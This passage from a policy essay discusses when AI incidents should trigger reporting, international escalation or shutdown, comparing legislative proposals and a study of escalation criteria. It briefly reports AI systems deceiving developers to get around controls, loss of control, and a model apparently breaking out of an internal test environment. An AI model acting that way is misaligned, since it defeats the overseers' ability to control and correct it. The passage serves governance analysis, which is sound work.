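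Regulators also have to decide which reports need an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination and tests them on ten cases. Five cases qualified, including the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Two others produced a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. Three kinds of event trigger escalation before anyone has proved harm: an AI system helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a system's weights, or a developer loses control of a system.

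Gomez and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act and California's transparency law generally require companies to report an incident only if it has caused some harm. There are a few exceptions, such as when a system deceives its developer to get around controls. Some of California's thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. No binding AI rule they examined required companies to report near misses. Developers are often the only ones who can see a near miss, and they have the least reason to report it.

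The same researchers wrote the test's criteria and judged the cases, and other people might have classified some of them differently. The test is also limited to ten cases from before July 2026.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Does someone have to be harmed? | Events inside a company's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Any of four kinds of covered incident | Only for one of the four | Excluded, though an escape from a test is arguable |
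| Ortega | Anything that weakens a claim in the national security case | No | Not covered before public release |
| Gomez and colleagues | Eight criteria, three of which cover immediate dangers, patterns and near misses | Not for immediate dangers or near misses | Mainly meant for systems already in use |

All three proposals predate the disclosure of the break-in and focus on systems that people outside the company can use. But the most important AI incident of the year happened during a company's internal test. This supports Elmore's advice to teach people a general understanding of the danger rather than a list of scenarios. Drafters could follow the same advice by basing the trigger on loss of control, wherever it happens. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, because one of its triggers is loss of control, with no proof of harm required. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, which wasn't written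 by a lawyer, interprets this trigger as one that would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment.

The break-in has strengthened the demand for outside investigators. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said at a discussion of the recent incidents that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. He called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

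None of these measures would automatically stop AI development after a serious incident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a halt that evidence of an acute danger might trigger, but it mostly lists research questions about how to prepare for one. The questions include what emergency plans the US government and AI developers need, whether officials would have several independent ways to switch off a data center, and whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. Such scenarios would spare the public a real disaster, but skeptics could easily dismiss them as staged, as they did with earlier laboratory results.

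### What preparation cannot fix

In the earlier illustration, each of the five links from incident to restraint had a 70% chance of holding, so the chance that all five would hold was about 17%. Drafting laws mainly helps with the last two, adopting a measure and making it work in time. If good drafting raised both to 90%, the overall chance would be 0.7³ × 0.9², or about 28%. Even if both were certain, it would be only 34%, because the public would still have to blame AI, see a sign of worse to come and demand restraint. Educating the public might strengthen these first three links, but it takes longer and its effects are harder to measure.

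Some facts remain unavailable however well people prepare. The first of the eight escalation criteria is whether AI helped cause the incident. Gomez and colleagues applied it to an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, and the case stopped there because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An assessment of a pandemic could stop for the same reason.

Opponents also prepare, as Nvidia probably did before it launched its alliance for open defensive tools. Officials can decline to use their powers. The Kill Switch Act would allow but not require the secretary of homeland security to order a shutdown, and a secretary who thought the United States was in a race with China might hesitate.

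A policy prepared in advance can still be a bad one. Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power by burning more coal and gas. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The law did what the anti-nuclear movement had wanted for decades, and on that estimate it caused far more deaths than radiation from Fukushima. A prepared AI law could go wrong similarly if its drafters had planned for a different danger from the one that arrived.
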